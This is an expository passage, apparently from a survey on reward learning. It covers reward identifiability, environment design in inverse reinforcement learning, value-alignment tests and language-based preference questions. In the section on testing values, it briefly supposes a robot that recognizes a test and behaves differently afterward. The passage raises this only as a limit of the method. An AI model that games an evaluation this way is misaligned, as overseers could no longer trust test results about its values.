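The choice of pairs can also prevent the robot from learning a feature's weight. If the robot holds the cup equally upright in both routes of every pair, the weight on uprightness has no effect on any answer. If the laptop is always next to the person, the robot can learn the combined weight on its distances from the laptop and the person, but not how much each distance matters.

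| What the answers leave open | Effect on choices in a new environment |
|---|---|
| The scale of the rewards | None |
| Potential shaping | None |
| The weight of a feature that never differed | Possibly wrong as soon as the feature varies |
| The separate weights of features that always changed together | Possibly wrong as soon as they come apart |

Rescaling the reward is harmless only if training maximizes the reward alone. Developers of language models often add a penalty for departing from the original model, as in Li and Yan's example. Doubling the rewards then has the same effect as halving this penalty, so it changes how the model behaves.

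### Asking in more than one environment

An agent that learns from a person's choices of action, instead of from finished results, faces a further ambiguity. Suppose a shortcut spills the coffee half the time, and the agent knows that taking it is worth 0 on average. A clean trip may be worth 10 and a spill −10, or the reverse. If a better floor reduces spills to 10%, the shortcut is worth 8 under the first reward function and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the odds have changed, a reward function learned this way may assign any value to an action. In this example, comparing a finished trip with a spill to one without would show which reward function is right.

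The learner can also change the environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers a learner that watches an agent act in its own best interest and tries to infer how much the agent values each place. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, and passes through square y when that is no detour. The learner can't tell from this whether y is worth a little to the agent or nothing. If the learner moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y, then y must be worth something to it.

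A learner that can build any environment with d places can estimate the value of each place to within ε, where the worst place has value 0 and the best has value 1. The number of experiments it needs is proportional to log(d/ε).

1. It pairs up the places and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. It repeats this with the winners until only the best place is left.
2. It finds the worst place in the same way.
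3. In every other place, it lets the agent either stay or take a gamble between the best and the worst. It adjusts the odds by binary search, for all places at once.

For 1,024 places and a precision of 1%, this takes 10 + 10 + 7 = 27 experiments. But each experiment shows what the agent does in every place, and asking about these choices one at a time would take 9,200 questions. Only the reward function's scale and zero point remain unknown, and they don't affect any decision.

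In practice, nobody can build arbitrary environments. When Amin and Singh's learner could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze, the best estimate from a single maze was still wrong by more than 5 about the reward of some square, where rewards went up to 10. They prove that choosing further mazes greedily comes close to the best possible choice. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends this approach to learners that must generalize to new tasks.

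*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to comparisons and designs the environment for each question. With ten simulated users, the method found the true reward within 15 rounds in both tests. In the street-map test, its reward error was 97% smaller than the best alternative's, but the resulting choices were only one percentage point more accurate. Those choices had been about 90% accurate from the start, so most of the remaining error in the reward did not affect them.

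A feature's importance can also depend on the situation. Distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot, so a robot that has asked about it only with the stove off will learn a weight of zero. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) show people two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a given feature. After 100 such questions, their robot needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons from simulated users as other methods did to learn a reward equally well. The other methods had started with 100 ordinary comparisons instead. In a further study, twelve people were able to answer the new questions, and they differed in how they wanted the situation to matter.

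### Checking an agent's values

Checking a rule can take far fewer questions than learning it, and Brown and colleagues show that the same is true of values. They want a test, like a driving test, that shows whether a robot's values match a person's.

Suppose the owner knows that her angle is 30 degrees and that any angle between 25 and 35 leads to the same best route. She can test a robot with two comparisons, one that splits the possible angles at 25 degrees and one at 35. Learning the robot's angle to within a thousandth of a degree would take 17 comparisons, but the test needs only two, however narrow the permitted range. With more features, the permitted region can have more sides, and each may need its own comparison. In one small grid world with three features, two comparisons were enough.

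Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to test a robot for every environment with the same places and reward. Amin and Singh's gambles suggest how this is possible. A tester who already knows what each place is worth can offer a gamble worth slightly more than each place in one environment and slightly less in the other. A robot with the same values takes the gambles in the first environment and turns down those in the second.

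The result needs strong assumptions. The tester must know the intended reward function exactly and be able to build any environment. The tester must also see what the robot would do in every place, so with 1,024 places the two environments involve about 2,000 choices. The robot must always choose what is best according to one fixed reward function. A robot that recognizes the test and behaves differently afterward breaks this assumption, so its answers don't prove anything about how it will behave after the test.

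Most people cannot write down their reward function, so the method first has to learn about it from comparisons. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. One test kept only six of the 100 comparisons a simulated person answered, and classified every reward function in the experiment correctly. In a pilot with answers from real people, accuracy was 72%.

### Putting the question into words

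A question can also name the feature the learner is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study robots that learn from demonstrations in which people neglected some features. Their robot keeps what it learned about the other features, discards what it seemed to learn about the neglected ones, and directs its comparisons at the neglected ones. In simulations, its learned reward was 13.0% better than that of a standard active method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten.

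Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The learned reward improved when the robot chose its questions in this way, and also when it told people which feature to focus on. Together, the two changes improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers had told the robot which feature it was missing, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify that feature itself. Being told which feature to focus on also made the questions easier to answer, but some participants disliked this because they wanted to balance all the features.

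The simulations showed a related drawback. When only one feature was missing, the benefit of naming it peaked after a few questions and then declined. Someone who looks only at the distance from the person shows that they prefer more of it, but not how much distance from the laptop they would give up to get it.

In *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants made 20 choices between two options. After each choice, the software displayed a statement of what it had inferred, such as "You value Tradition Adherence", which the participant could confirm or remove. These responses can separate features that a choice alone can't distinguish, provided that people know their own reasons.

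Language models can write questions about preferences. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a Gemma model to do this. Its score on ROUGE, a measure of how closely text matches a reference, rose from 0.4 to 0.68. However, another language model simulated the user, and matching a reference text is weak evidence that the questions would help serve a real person.

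People may also not want to answer questions. In a study of 50 participants and 230 items, *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that people most often preferred a direct answer over a follow-up question from the model. The follow-up questions were meant to show curiosity and did not specifically ask about preferences. Participants were most receptive to them when the original request was for advice or for help with creative work or research.
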